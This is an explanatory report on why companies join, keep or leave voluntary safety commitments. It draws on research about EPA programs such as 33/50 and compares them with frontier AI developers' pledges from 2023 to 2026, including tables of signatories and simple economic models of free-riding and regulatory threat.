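# Why firms join, keep and abandon voluntary AI safety commitments

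## What are voluntary AI safety commitments, and why would a firm make one?

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a company's public promise to do more for safety than the law requires, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or letting outsiders examine it. Companies usually make these promises as members of a voluntary program, which is a set of published commitments that firms may join or leave. Since July 2023, governments, industry bodies and the companies themselves have set up several of these programs for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

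Keeping the promises takes money and time. Engineers who spend a month testing whether a model could help someone make a bioweapon can't spend that month improving it, and a model held back for tests earns nothing while a rival's is on sale. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The next day OpenAI's president signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Most of the leading developers have signed several pledges, and a few have signed nearly everything on offer, even though a firm that cared only about beating its rivals would seem to do better by letting them take on such burdens alone.

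### Who runs these programs

Environmental policy has a much longer record with voluntary programs than AI policy does, and most of the research on them comes from that field. The political scientist Aseem Prakash reports in *Factors in Firms and Industries Affecting the Outcomes of Voluntary Measures* that by the early 2000s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had sponsored more than 40 voluntary programs, and Japan had some 30,000 local agreements, many between a single firm and a town. Prakash sorts the programs by sponsor, the body that sets a program up and runs it.

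Governments sponsor many of the best-known voluntary commitments. The EPA's 33/50 program, launched in 1991, asked manufacturers to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. In AI, the White House obtained commitments from developers in 2023. Industry associations run other programs. The American Chemistry Council has Responsible Care, a code of conduct for chemical companies. The AI counterpart is the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon when Wang, Huang and colleagues studied them in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). A firm can also act as its own sponsor. Some manufacturers publish environmental reports that no law requires, and some AI developers publish a frontier safety framework, which states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for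 and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic first published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

Who sponsors a program affects what happens when a member falls short. A government can threaten to pass a law, an association has to discipline the companies that pay its dues, and a firm that wrote its own policy can rewrite it. These categories don't cover every sponsor, since charities and other private bodies also sponsor programs, as the World Wildlife Fund did with the Forest Stewardship Council's scheme for timber.

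### The pledges since 2023

This series of AI commitments began with the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which seven companies accepted that July. The White House announced eight more companies that September in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In May 2024, sixteen organizations agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

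Three more pledges were announced within ten weeks in the autumn of 2026. The first was the White House accord, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The other two were the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), from the Élysée, the French president's office, and the principles announced in the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026).

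Sources differ on who signed the Paris Declaration and the Dumfries House Principles. The Dutch government's copy of the Paris text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine governments and nine companies. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies, the additional one being Sakana AI. The Ditchley Foundation says companies contributed to the Dumfries House Principles, while LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites the BBC and calls those companies signatories.

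| Date | Instrument | Sponsor | Companies | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | White House | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Eight promises on testing, security and public trust |
| September 2023 | White House commitments, second round | White House | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | The same eight promises, with a changed scope |
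| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | UK and Republic of Korea governments | Nine from the US (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI) and seven from elsewhere (Cohere, G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai) | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, and stop if risks cannot be kept below them |
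| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | European Commission | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, among others | A way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act on transparency, copyright and safety |
| September 2026 | White House accord | White House | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to read the audits |
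| November 2026 | Paris Call | Élysée | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia, on Government.nl's list | Common evaluation methods, shutdown mechanisms, incident reporting |
| December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Ditchley Foundation, after a meeting convened by King Charles III | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, among others, by LaCasse's account | Ten principles for "human-centred" AI |

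Anthropic and OpenAI appear in every row except September 2023, when the White House added other firms to a list that already included these two. Google and Meta did not join the Paris Call. Only the EU Code is backed by a binding law.

The 2023 text contains eight promises. Companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share what they learned about risks with one another, governments and researchers. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and to make it easy for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. The other four promises were to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, to report publicly what their systems can and cannot do, to study societal risks such as bias, and to build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change. Some of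 these promises require much more of a company than others. Protecting weights against a determined thief is expensive, but most of these companies would have built AI for medicine without a pledge.

The scope of the commitments changed between the two rounds. As Wang and colleagues point out, the July commitments covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 listed among the models to surpass. Read literally, this meant that a company behind the leaders had no obligations for a new model that only matched theirs. In September the White House changed the comparison to the signing company's own most advanced model, so that the commitments would apply to a trailing company whenever it improved on its own work. Signatories said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. Apple joined in July 2024,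 bringing the total to sixteen.

The Seoul text gives more detail on how a company should decide that a model is too dangerous. Each signatory agrees to assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", during training. It also agrees to set thresholds, which are levels of severe risk it would consider intolerable unless it could reduce them, and to explain how it will keep risks below them and what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model. The text also covers internal responsibilities, continued investment in safety, and openness about how the company is carrying out its commitments. The companies agreed to publish a framework covering these points before the next summit, in France.

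That promise not to deploy is the most demanding part of either pledge, but the company that signs it controls most of what would trigger it. The company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors", and judges whether a model has crossed them. It may withhold commercially sensitive information where disclosure would do disproportionate harm. Its approach "may evolve in the future", as long as it explains the change publicly. In effect, two governments sponsored a program that mainly required each member to write its own.

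More names came later: the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records additions in February 2025.

### What a firm gets out of joining

Prakash lists many reasons for firms to volunteer, some of them commercial. Pollution is often wasted material, so cutting it can save money. In the EPA's Green Lights program, which advised companies on efficient lighting, many members saved enough on electricity to earn about 50% a year on their investment. A large customer may also insist, as Ford did when it required its suppliers to obtain certification under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Other reasons are strategic. A firm may hope to head off a law, shape it, or see its own high standard become a legal requirement that rivals will struggle to meet. Some managers also join because they think it is right.

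The waste-saving motive looks weak for AI developers. Testing a model may reveal faults that customers would have complained about, but a bioweapons evaluation doesn't produce savings, such as a lower electricity bill, that would cover its cost. Prakash himself notes a widespread belief that firms have already made the easy savings, which leaves benefits that are harder to quantify. The main one is a good reputation with regulators, customers, employees and the public.

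Prakash and another political scientist, Matthew Potoski, built a theory of voluntary programs around that good name. They treat a program as a club whose members bear the cost of behaving better than the law requires and, in return, share a reputation that outsiders cannot claim. Economists call such a benefit a club good because one member's use of it leaves no less for the others, and the club can exclude non-members. Excluding them from the reputation requires that people can tell who belongs, so programs use a logo, a certificate or a published list of signatories. The resulting cleaner air or safer AI benefits everyone, including non-members.

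Suppose a program's reputation is worth $10 million a year to a firm, and keeping the program's promises costs $8 million. The firm gains $2 million by joining. But if the public cannot tell members from non-members and thinks better of the whole industry, a firm that stays out might still get $9 million of the benefit. Joining would then cost $8 million and add only $1 million. The firm would do better by free-riding, which means enjoying the benefit of others' effort without contributing. If every firm makes the same calculation, none joins and there is no benefit to share.

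Free riding is less of an obstacle when some firms are very large. Prakash writes that big chemical companies designed and promoted Responsible Care because they received enough of the goodwill to tolerate smaller firms that benefited without contributing. A handful of AI developers may be in a similar position. When one AI company has an accident, the public and legislators may well hold it against the others, and the best-known companies have the most to lose.

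A club can also fail because its own members break their promises. A member can sign, collect the $10 million and skip the $8 million of work. Let *B* be the value of the good name, *c* the cost of keeping the promises and *p* the chance that someone catches a firm that breaks them, in which case it loses the good name for that year. An honest member earns *B* − *c*, and a shirker earns (1 − *p*)*B* on average. Honesty pays only if *p* is at least *c*/*B*, which here is 80%. If the sponsor tightens the rules so that compliance costs $9 million, the required chance of detection rises to 90%. A more demanding program therefore needs better policing too, unless a firm that is caught loses more than one year's value of the good name. Shirking also leads to more shirking, because a club full of shirkers soon loses the good name that made honesty worthwhile.

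Sponsors can raise *p* with audits and public disclosure. Prakash, drawing on earlier work, ranks audits by how credible they are to outsiders. From least to most credible, they are audits by the firm itself, by its industry association, by an outside auditor the firm pays, and by an outsider it does not pay. The 2023 White House commitments included none of these audits, and Wang and colleagues found that nobody had created any mechanism to monitor the commitments. The 2026 accord provides for an independent external auditor, though Duball noted that the White House had announced no means of enforcement.

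### Joining, staying and changing conduct

The question "Do voluntary programs work?" combines three outcomes that researchers measure separately. Joining is the simplest to count. Prakash reports that 1,300 of the nearly 10,000 facilities the EPA approached about its 33/50 program, or 13%, agreed to take part.

It is hard to define what counts as staying in a voluntary commitment. A company can remain on a list of signatories while weakening its promise, and the Seoul text allows revisions as long as the company explains them. A pledge can also last longer than the policy around it. The US government later rescinded the executive order on AI that President Biden had issued after the 2023 commitments, but nobody revoked the commitments.

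The outcome that matters most for safety is how a firm's conduct differs from what it would have been had the firm never joined. No one can observe what the firm would have done, so researchers have to estimate it, and the obvious methods tend to overstate the program's effect.

Selection bias is the error of crediting a program with differences that already existed between the firms that joined and those that did not. It is a constant danger with voluntary commitments because a promise is easiest to make for firms that already planned to do what it asks. Suppose the firms that join an emissions program cut their emissions by 20%, but had already ordered cleaner equipment and would have cut emissions by 18% anyway. The program's real effect is 2 percentage points, not 20. If the firms that stayed out had no new equipment on order and cut emissions by 5%, comparing the two groups would credit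 the program with 15 points, more than seven times its real effect.

The 33/50 figures show how easy it is to make this error. Prakash reports that releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 46.9% between 1990 and 1995, against 25.3% for other chemicals on the same federal register, and he takes this as a sign that the program helped. It may have, but the EPA had chosen the 17 partly because known techniques could reduce them, so they might have fallen faster anyway. The comparison is also between chemicals rather than firms, so it gives little evidence of whether the firms that joined did better than those that refused. The program also measured progress from 1988, three years before it began. Releases had already dropped by 15.4% by 1990, which is more than a quarter of the total fall to 1995.

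Researchers have two main ways to reduce this bias. One is matching, in which they compare each firm that joined with a non-joiner that was similar in size, industry and past emissions before the first firm joined. In the example above, a good match would be a non-joiner that also had new equipment on order. It would have cut its emissions by 18%, so the comparison would show the 2-point effect. But researchers can match firms only on characteristics they can observe. If joiners differ from non-joiners in how much their managers care about pollution, and no database records that, the bias remains.

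The other method uses an instrumental variable, something that makes firms more likely to join but has no other effect on their emissions. Suppose a sponsor sends early invitations to some firms but not to other, similar firms. 30% of the invited firms join, compared with 10% of the rest, and the invited firms cut emissions by 0.4 points more on average. If the invitation affected emissions only by getting firms to join, the whole 0.4 points must come from the extra 20% of firms that joined because they were invited. Dividing 0.4 by 0.2 gives an average effect of 2 points for those firms.

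McGuire, Hoang and Prakash (2017), in *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution*, applied a version of this to 33/50, with data on about 12,000 plants. Their instrument was whether a plant's parent company was among the first 600 that the EPA invited. The EPA first invited the largest emitters of the 17 chemicals, so the researchers also adjusted for each parent company's emissions in 1990. Even with that adjustment, a company that was invited may have cut its emissions because it was nervous about the regulator, whether or not it joined. If so, the method would wrongly credit the program with the effect of the invitation.

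With that caveat, McGuire and colleagues found that participation made plants between 9% and 35% more likely to adopt a given pollution-control practice while the program ran. The effect was strongest for treating waste, which the EPA ranked below preventing it. After the program ended in 1995, participants remained more likely to recycle, recover or treat their waste, but were no longer more likely to prevent it.

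There is far less evidence on AI developers. Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen White House signatories on how well their public record matched their promises, and the companies that signed earlier tended to score higher. Signing early may have changed these companies, or they may already have been doing more of what they later pledged, since the White House first approached companies it regarded as leaders.

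## Which firms join voluntary programs?

The EPA recruited for its 33/50 program by starting with the companies it most wanted, much as the White House later did with AI developers. In March 1991 it wrote to the chief executives of the "Top 600", the largest emitters of the program's 17 chemicals, though mergers and a corrected mailing list reduced the group to 509 companies. It wrote to another 4,534 companies that July and about 2,500 more over the next three years.

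Accepting the invitation was easy because the 33% and 50% goals applied to the national total, so a company could set its own target and timetable, or make a general promise without a number. The EPA had no penalty for refusing, dropping out or missing a target. It offered members certificates, workshops on preventing pollution and a mention in its progress reports. The agency's closing report, EPA (1999), gives the response to each round of letters.

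| Invitation | Companies | Joined | Share that joined | 1988 releases (million pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1991, largest emitters | 509 | 328 | 64% | 993 |
| July 1991 | 4,534 | 819 | 18% | 367 |
| July 1992 to January 1994 | 2,512 | 140 | 6% | 45 |
| Never invited | 2,612 | 7 | 0.3% | 89 |
| All | 10,167 | 1,294 | 13% | 1,496 |

"Releases" here include waste that a plant sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal. The 13% participation rate that Prakash quotes is the share of companies, not facilities, that joined, and it is calculated from a total that includes 2,612 companies the EPA never contacted. Of the companies the EPA invited, 17% joined. But the companies that joined had produced 62% of the 1988 releases, and the 328 from the first round alone had produced 54%. A program can therefore cover most of the pollution even with a low participation rate.

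### Size, emissions and attention from the regulator

The economists Seema Arora and Timothy Cason made the earliest studies of who joined. *An Experiment in Voluntary Environmental Regulation* (1995) found that large firms with substantial releases were the most likely to join, in industries where many companies each held a small share of the market. Arora and Cason summarized the work for general readers in *Resources* (May 1994). Their sample had more than 7,000 firms, of which 1,100 had joined.

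With other factors held constant, firms were more likely to join if they had more employees, released more pounds of the chemicals, or released more kinds of them. The number of plants a firm had made no difference, and profitability made no significant difference. In some circumstances, though, firms that released a lot per dollar of sales were less likely to join, probably because switching chemicals would have cost them more relative to their income.

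The largest gap in participation that Arora and Cason reported was between companies the EPA consulted extensively and those it contacted little. Participation reached 60% at one point among the first group, which the EPA also invited first. It stayed below 15% among the roughly 6,000 companies invited later. The EPA's persistence may have helped. An early press release counted 236 commitments from the first round, which eventually produced 328. But the companies invited first were also the biggest polluters, so a simple comparison can't separate the effect of their emissions from that of the EPA's attention.

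The economists Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna tried to separate the effect of a firm's emissions from the effect of being invited early. They compared 197 publicly traded firms that joined with 171 that did not. In their *Sensitivity Analysis* (2011), the joiners released an average of 2.13 million pounds of the chemicals in 1990, against 0.29 million for the others, and had an average of 15.5 plants, against 6.4. Two-thirds of the joiners had been in the first round of invitations, compared with 13% of the rest. The main paper, *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (2011), estimated how strongly emissions predicted joining, with and without an adjustment for being in that first round. The adjustment cut the estimate by more than half. Big polluters probably joined more often partly because they were more likely to be invited in the first round.

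Many companies stayed out, even very large ones. *The Appeal of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Videras and Alberini, 2000) followed 218 manufacturers in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Of these, 56% took part in 33/50, 31% in the Green Lights lighting program, and 34% in WasteWi$e, a newer EPA program to reduce office paper, packaging and other solid waste. The paper used probit models, which estimate how each trait changes a firm's probability of joining with the others held fixed.

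Larger firms were more likely to join each of the three programs. But once Videras and Alberini added measures of how each firm managed its environmental affairs, size was no longer a statistically significant predictor for 33/50 or Green Lights. Publishing an environmental report predicted participation more consistently. It raised the likelihood of joining by 29% for Green Lights and 23% for WasteWi$e, and it also predicted joining 33/50. Large firms may join partly because they already have a public environmental image to maintain.

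Firms that tied managers' pay to environmental performance were more likely to join 33/50 but less likely to join WasteWi$e. EPA officials told the researchers that the agency did not consider membership alone to be evidence of good performance. Managers whose pay depended on results may have decided that a program about office paper wasn't worth their time.

### Consumers, research and trade associations

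If firms join voluntary programs for their reputation, those that sell to the public should be more likely to join than those that sell to other businesses. Early evidence supported this. Arora and Cason (1996), in *Why Do Firms Volunteer to Exceed Environmental Regulations?*, found higher participation in industries with more consumer contact. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied the US chemical industry and also found that firms close to final consumers were more likely to join. They concluded that public recognition was a strong incentive. (This is Madhu Khanna, not the Neha Khanna who worked with Vidovic.)

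Later researchers mostly did not find that makers of consumer goods were more likely to join 33/50. Videras and Alberini found no such effect, even when they looked only at chemical firms, although they did find that makers of consumer goods were 17% more likely to join WasteWi$e. In Vidovic and Khanna's sample, firms that sold final goods were slightly less likely to join 33/50.

Videras and Alberini suggest that timing explains the difference. Their data on 33/50 cover 1993 to 1995, when the program's success seemed secure and publicity may have mattered less than in 1991. Timing can't be the whole explanation, because Vidovic and Khanna date all the joining in their sample to 1991. The studies also measured consumer contact differently. Arora and Cason's article in *Resources* used an industry's advertising budget, while the later studies classified individual firms by what they sold.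 An industry that advertises heavily could have many firms in the program for some other reason, such as an active trade association. Shoppers also probably didn't know which firms belonged. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, point out that even a researcher needed some effort to get the names.

The results on research spending are just as mixed. Arora and Cason found more joining in industries that spent heavily on research, and Vidovic and Khanna found the same for firms that spent a larger share of their sales on it. Videras and Alberini, who measured research spending per employee, found that heavy spenders were less likely to join 33/50 and more likely to join WasteWi$e. Either result is plausible, since a research-intensive firm can find cheaper ways to cut pollution, while a firm that does little research may join to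 learn from the others. The negative result for 33/50 loses statistical significance once the model includes the firms' environmental practices and past violations.

Trade associations can increase participation in a voluntary program. Arora and Cason attributed the chemical industry's high participation in 33/50 partly to its trade association, which required every member to join Responsible Care, a program with similar goals. They also found that members of Green Lights were significantly more likely to join 33/50, and concluded that some "environmentally conscious" firms tend to join several programs. Videras and Alberini found much less evidence of this pattern among large manufacturers. After they accounted for each firm's traits, joining one of the three programs they studied was not significantly correlated with joining another. Some firms may therefore join several programs because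 their traits make them likely to join each one.

### Do past violations predict joining?

A firm in trouble with a regulator might join the regulator's program hoping for gentler treatment. Arora and Cason found that past fines under the Clean Air Act made no difference to whether a firm joined 33/50. But Khanna and Damon found that chemical firms were more likely to join if they were responsible for Superfund sites, which are old toxic waste sites that US law makes polluters pay to clean up.

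Videras and Alberini also found that firms with more Superfund notices or corrective actions, in which regulators require a company to clean up hazardous waste, were more likely to join 33/50. For a firm with the average 56% chance of joining, their estimates imply that one more corrective action raised the chance by about 11 percentage points, and ten more Superfund notices by about 5. The pattern did not hold for other programs. Clean Air Act fines did not predict joining Green Lights, and firms with many Superfund notices were slightly less likely to join WasteWi$e.

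Much of the disagreement comes from treating different kinds of regulatory trouble as one. Vidovic and Khanna measured both Superfund liability and Clean Air Act enforcement in the same sample. Firms that joined 33/50 were responsible for an average of 6.7 Superfund sites, compared with 1.0 for other firms, and the number of sites predicted joining even after adjusting for emissions. Clean Air Act inspections and enforcement actions did not predict joining. In total, all three studies that examined Superfund liability found a link to joining 33/50, while two that examined air-pollution penalties found none. However, Innes and Sam found evidence that firms joined in the hope of fewer inspections.

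The difference plausibly arises because a fine is usually over once it is paid, whereas a company with Superfund sites has learned how much toxic waste can cost decades later, and 33/50 offered help in producing less of it. The number of sites may also reflect a long history of heavy manufacturing. An old chemical company will have sent waste to many dumps, regardless of how it behaves now, and will still use or release many of the 17 chemicals that it could cut.

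### How much of the reduction did the program cause?

The EPA reported that members cut their releases by 64% between 1988 and 1995, while non-members cut theirs by 40%. But the agency's totals show that future members were already cutting faster before the program began, by about 10.8% a year from 1988 to 1990, compared with 3.6% for the others. From 1990 to 1995, the rates rose to 14.6% and 8.5%. Members still cut faster, but the non-members' rate rose slightly more, by 4.9 percentage points compared with 3.8.

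That comparison shows that the 24-point gap between the groups is a poor measure of the program's effect, but it doesn't prove that the program failed. Arora and Cason thought the program had also helped non-members by making safer substitutes easier to get. Membership also didn't guarantee progress. Of the 779 members whose pledges the EPA could measure against 1988, 186 missed them, and releases from those 186 rose by 1% between 1990 and 1995.

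Khanna and Damon corrected for differences between joiners and non-joiners and still found that participation reduced chemical firms' releases between 1991 and 1993. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, reexamined the question with firms from 19 industry groups and concluded that the decline from 1991 to 1995 came from a trend independent of the program. Innes and Sam explain that the effect Khanna and Damon found disappeared once the model allowed for changes that affected all firms in the same year.

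Several such changes were under way. The government had recently begun publishing each factory's toxic releases, which could embarrass the companies near the top of the list. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, was also phasing out two of the 17 chemicals. Those two made up less than 15% of the 1988 releases, and the EPA found that releases of the other 15 fell by 50% by 1995, so the treaty explains only part of the decline.

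The EPA counted a company as a member even if only one of its plants took part. In their 2011 paper, Vidovic and Khanna compared 126 plants that had made their own commitments with 1,908 other plants that belonged to member companies. Between 1991 and 1995, the committed plants cut releases by 46.3% and the others by 42.8%. After adjusting for other influences, they found no significant effect of commitment in two of the three main versions of their model.

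This evidence is weaker than it sounds. In the first version of the model, the committed plants' releases were an estimated 43% or so lower than they would otherwise have been, with a 95% range from 75% lower to 29% higher. That range is too wide to rule out a large benefit, and the third version did show a significant one. Comparing plants within a company would also miss the effect of a chief executive's promise if it led every plant there to cut back. Vidovic and Khanna acknowledge that the sample may be unrepresentative. Among all the member companies' plants in the EPA's records, the gap was wider, at 52.3% against 39.5%. They repeated the analysis on 8,583 plants, including those of non-member companies, and again found no significant effect.

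*Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) also used plant-level data but reached the opposite conclusion, that participants cut their releases significantly faster. When Vidovic and Khanna applied the method from an earlier draft of that paper to their own data, participation appeared to increase emissions, though the evidence was weak. Even with a public register, thousands of companies and two decades to work with, researchers still disagree about whether the program had any effect, but they agree much more about who joined.

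### Which AI developers sign the most pledges?

Four of the AI pledges have full lists of original signatories or later joiners to compare: the 2023 White House commitments, the Seoul commitments as announced in May 2024, the 2026 White House accord and the Paris Call (using the Dutch government's list). Together they have 27 signatories.

| Pledges signed, out of four | Companies |
|---|---|
| Four | Anthropic, OpenAI |
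| Three | Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft |
| Two | Amazon, IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Nvidia, xAI |
| One | Adobe, Apple, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, G42, Hugging Face, Naver, Palantir, Salesforce, Samsung, Scale AI, Stability AI, Synthesia, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

A few dozen firms are enough to describe who joined but too few to support statistical inference. Their traits overlap so much that no model could separate the effects, and the companies watch one another's decisions, so their choices aren't independent. The table also leaves out every developer that signed none of the four commitments, which is like studying the 33/50 program without the firms that declined to join.

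In 2025, six companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association. They signed an average of 3.2 of the four pledges, while the other 21 companies averaged 1.3. The pattern resembles the chemical industry's, but the Forum doesn't seem to bind its members to sign as a group, since Google and Meta stayed out of the Paris Call, and Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list for the 2026 accord. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, days after accepting the White House commitments, so whatever made them willing to sign may also have led them to form the association.

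The companies that sign the most pledges tend to build the most capable models, and so account for much of the risk that the pledges address. In this respect they resemble the high-emitting firms that joined 33/50. xAI fits the pattern less well, with two signatures. Size alone is a poor predictor of how many pledges a company signs. Apple and Samsung are among the largest companies in the world and signed one each, while Anthropic and OpenAI, with far fewer employees, signed all four.

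Whether a company sells to consumers doesn't explain whether it joins, either. OpenAI and Google have enormous consumer businesses, but so do Apple and Samsung, and Anthropic sells mainly to other businesses.

Companies known for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, generally sign fewer pledges. Meta signed three and Mistral two, while Stability AI, Black Forest Labs, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu signed one each. A company can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied, which makes some safety promises harder to keep. Most of these companies are also smaller than Meta and based outside the United States. The category is blurred, since OpenAI and Google have released open-weight models too.

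Home country may matter mainly because it affects which companies are invited. Eleven of the 27 companies are based outside the United States, and nine of those signed only one pledge. The Korean and Emirati companies appear only on the Seoul list, which the Korean government co-sponsored, and several European ones only on the French list. Zhipu is the only Chinese company in the table. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, is on none of the four lists, which could mean that it refused or that nobody invited it. A list of signatories doesn't show whether a missing company declined or was never invited, whereas the EPA recorded the companies it had never contacted.

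## How much does the threat of regulation matter?

A company that expects a costly law has a reason to volunteer for something cheaper if doing so makes the law less likely. The strength of that reason depends on the regulatory threat, which is the probability that the law passes multiplied by its cost to the company. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) contains the best-known model of this.

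In their model, a regulator bargains with a firm over how much pollution it will cut. If the talks fail, the legislature may pass a law. Suppose the law would cost the firm $100 million and has a 40% chance of passing. Refusing to cooperate then costs the firm $40 million on average, so it will spend up to that amount on voluntary cuts. The most a firm will accept is the cost of the law multiplied by its chance of passing, so halving that chance halves the limit.

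The firm may agree to much less than its limit. A regulator that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer will get nearly $40 million of effort, while a firm in a stronger bargaining position will agree to far less. A voluntary agreement can therefore protect the environment better or worse than the law would have.

### Six firms and one law

Most laws threaten a whole industry, so each firm has a chance to leave the work of preventing them to others. Suppose a law has a 40% chance of passing and would cost each of six firms $100 million. Legislators will hold off if at least four of the firms join a voluntary program that costs each member $30 million.

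Four firms join and two free-ride. A firm that knows exactly three others have joined can pay $30 million to remove the threat or stay out and face an expected cost of $40 million, so it joins. A fifth firm would get the same protection without paying, so it stays out. The four members are worse off than the free riders but better off than they would be with no program. If the chance of a law drops to 20%, its expected cost falls to $20 million per firm, and no firm will pay $30 million to avoid it.

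Even at 40%, the program can fail to start. A firm that joins alone pays $30 million and still faces the law, so no firm joins if each expects the others to stay out. A sponsor therefore has to bring in several firms at once, which may be one reason governments like to announce AI pledges with several companies already signed up.

Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied free-riding when the threat is a pollution tax. In their simplest example, two identical firms emit 10 units each, and the regulator wants to cut the total from 20 units to 16. Cutting two units costs a firm $4, but cutting four costs $16, because each further cut is harder. If the firms miss the target, a tax will reduce each firm's profit from $100 to $64. A firm whose rival does nothing will therefore make the whole cut itself and earn $84, while the rival keeps its $100. The industry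 meets the target but spends $16, when splitting the cut evenly would have cost $8.

A voluntary program can therefore succeed even if some firms free-ride. This depends on firms being able to do each other's share, which they can when the goal is to cut total emissions but mostly can't in AI safety. If four of six developers test their models thoroughly, the other two developers' models are still untested.

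A firm can also use voluntary action to discourage people from campaigning for a law. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modeled this strategy, preemption by self-regulation, in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Campaigning is expensive, so environmental groups will do it only if they expect to gain more than they spend. Suppose a law would be worth $50 million to them and winning it would cost $40 million, for a net gain of $10 million. If the industry voluntarily makes improvements worth $11 million to them, the law would add only $39 million, which is less than the campaign would cost. The industry has then avoided the law by making about a fifth of the improvements the law would have required. The groups are also slightly better off, because they gain $11 million instead of $10 million.

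Firms can also lobby to make a law less likely. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant 2003) models the probability of a law as partly dependent on lobbying. In the six-firm example, the voluntary program costs the industry $120 million. If $30 million of lobbying could cut the chance of a law from 40% to 10%, the firms' expected cost, including the lobbying, would be $90 million, and they would have no reason to set up the program.

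Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, questions whether government-sponsored voluntary programs depend on the threat of regulation. Governments may offer publicity and a little technical help because political opposition has made a binding measure impossible, in which case a voluntary program can be a sign that the threat is weak.

### Did threatened firms join?

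The EPA said its 33/50 program on toxic chemicals was "enforcement neutral", meaning a company would get no extra scrutiny for refusing and no relief for joining. Innes and Sam tested this with data on 319 manufacturers and their 1,257 plants from 1989 to 1995. In the two years before the program, the firms that later joined averaged 13.5 Clean Air Act inspections, compared with 2.6 for the others. Regulators had taken enforcement action against 42% of the joiners and 10% of the rest.

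Joiners were also much bigger, and big firms get more inspections. A past enforcement action still predicted joining when size, emissions and industry were held constant. The number of inspections did too, but in the fuller versions of the model this result was significant only at the 10% level, meaning chance alone would produce one at least as strong up to one time in ten.

Joining also seems to have benefited firms. By 1995, membership had reduced inspections by an estimated 0.25 a year per plant, about 17% of the average, after adjusting for the plant's recent emissions. Innes and Sam conclude that regulators quietly rewarded members and that firms had expected them to. Inspectors may instead have noticed improvements at members' plants that did not show up in the emissions figures, but the prospect of fewer inspections would still have given firms a reason to join.

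The evidence that firms join to preempt a future law is weaker. Innes and Sam used membership of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, in a firm's home state as a sign of how likely stricter rules were. Firms in states with more members were more likely to join, but the result was significant only at the 10% level, and the relationship reversed once membership rose about a fifth above the sample average. Before any adjustment, joiners came from states with fewer members. Maxwell and colleagues had also found a positive relationship, with total toxic releases falling faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. States with many environmentalists differ in many ways besides the chance of a new law, so neither result isolates the effect of the threat.

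The researchers also tested for fear of boycotts. Of the firms that joined, 38% were in industries whose products activists were boycotting, compared with 25% of those that didn't join. The adjusted result was again significant only at the 10% level, and no firm in the sample was the target of a boycott.

Arora and Cason, and later Vidovic and Khanna, found no such link between air-pollution enforcement and joining. The EPA's invitations may explain the disagreement. Vidovic and Khanna adjusted for whether a firm was in the first round of letters, while the 2004 version of Innes and Sam's paper did not. If the EPA tended to invite the firms it inspected most, inspections would predict joining even if they hadn't influenced any firm's decision.

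The contrast Videras and Alberini found between programs does support the enforcement explanation. If firms join to ease pressure from regulators, a bad record should matter most in programs that cover heavily regulated pollution. The 33/50 program covered such pollution, while the programs on lighting and office waste did not.

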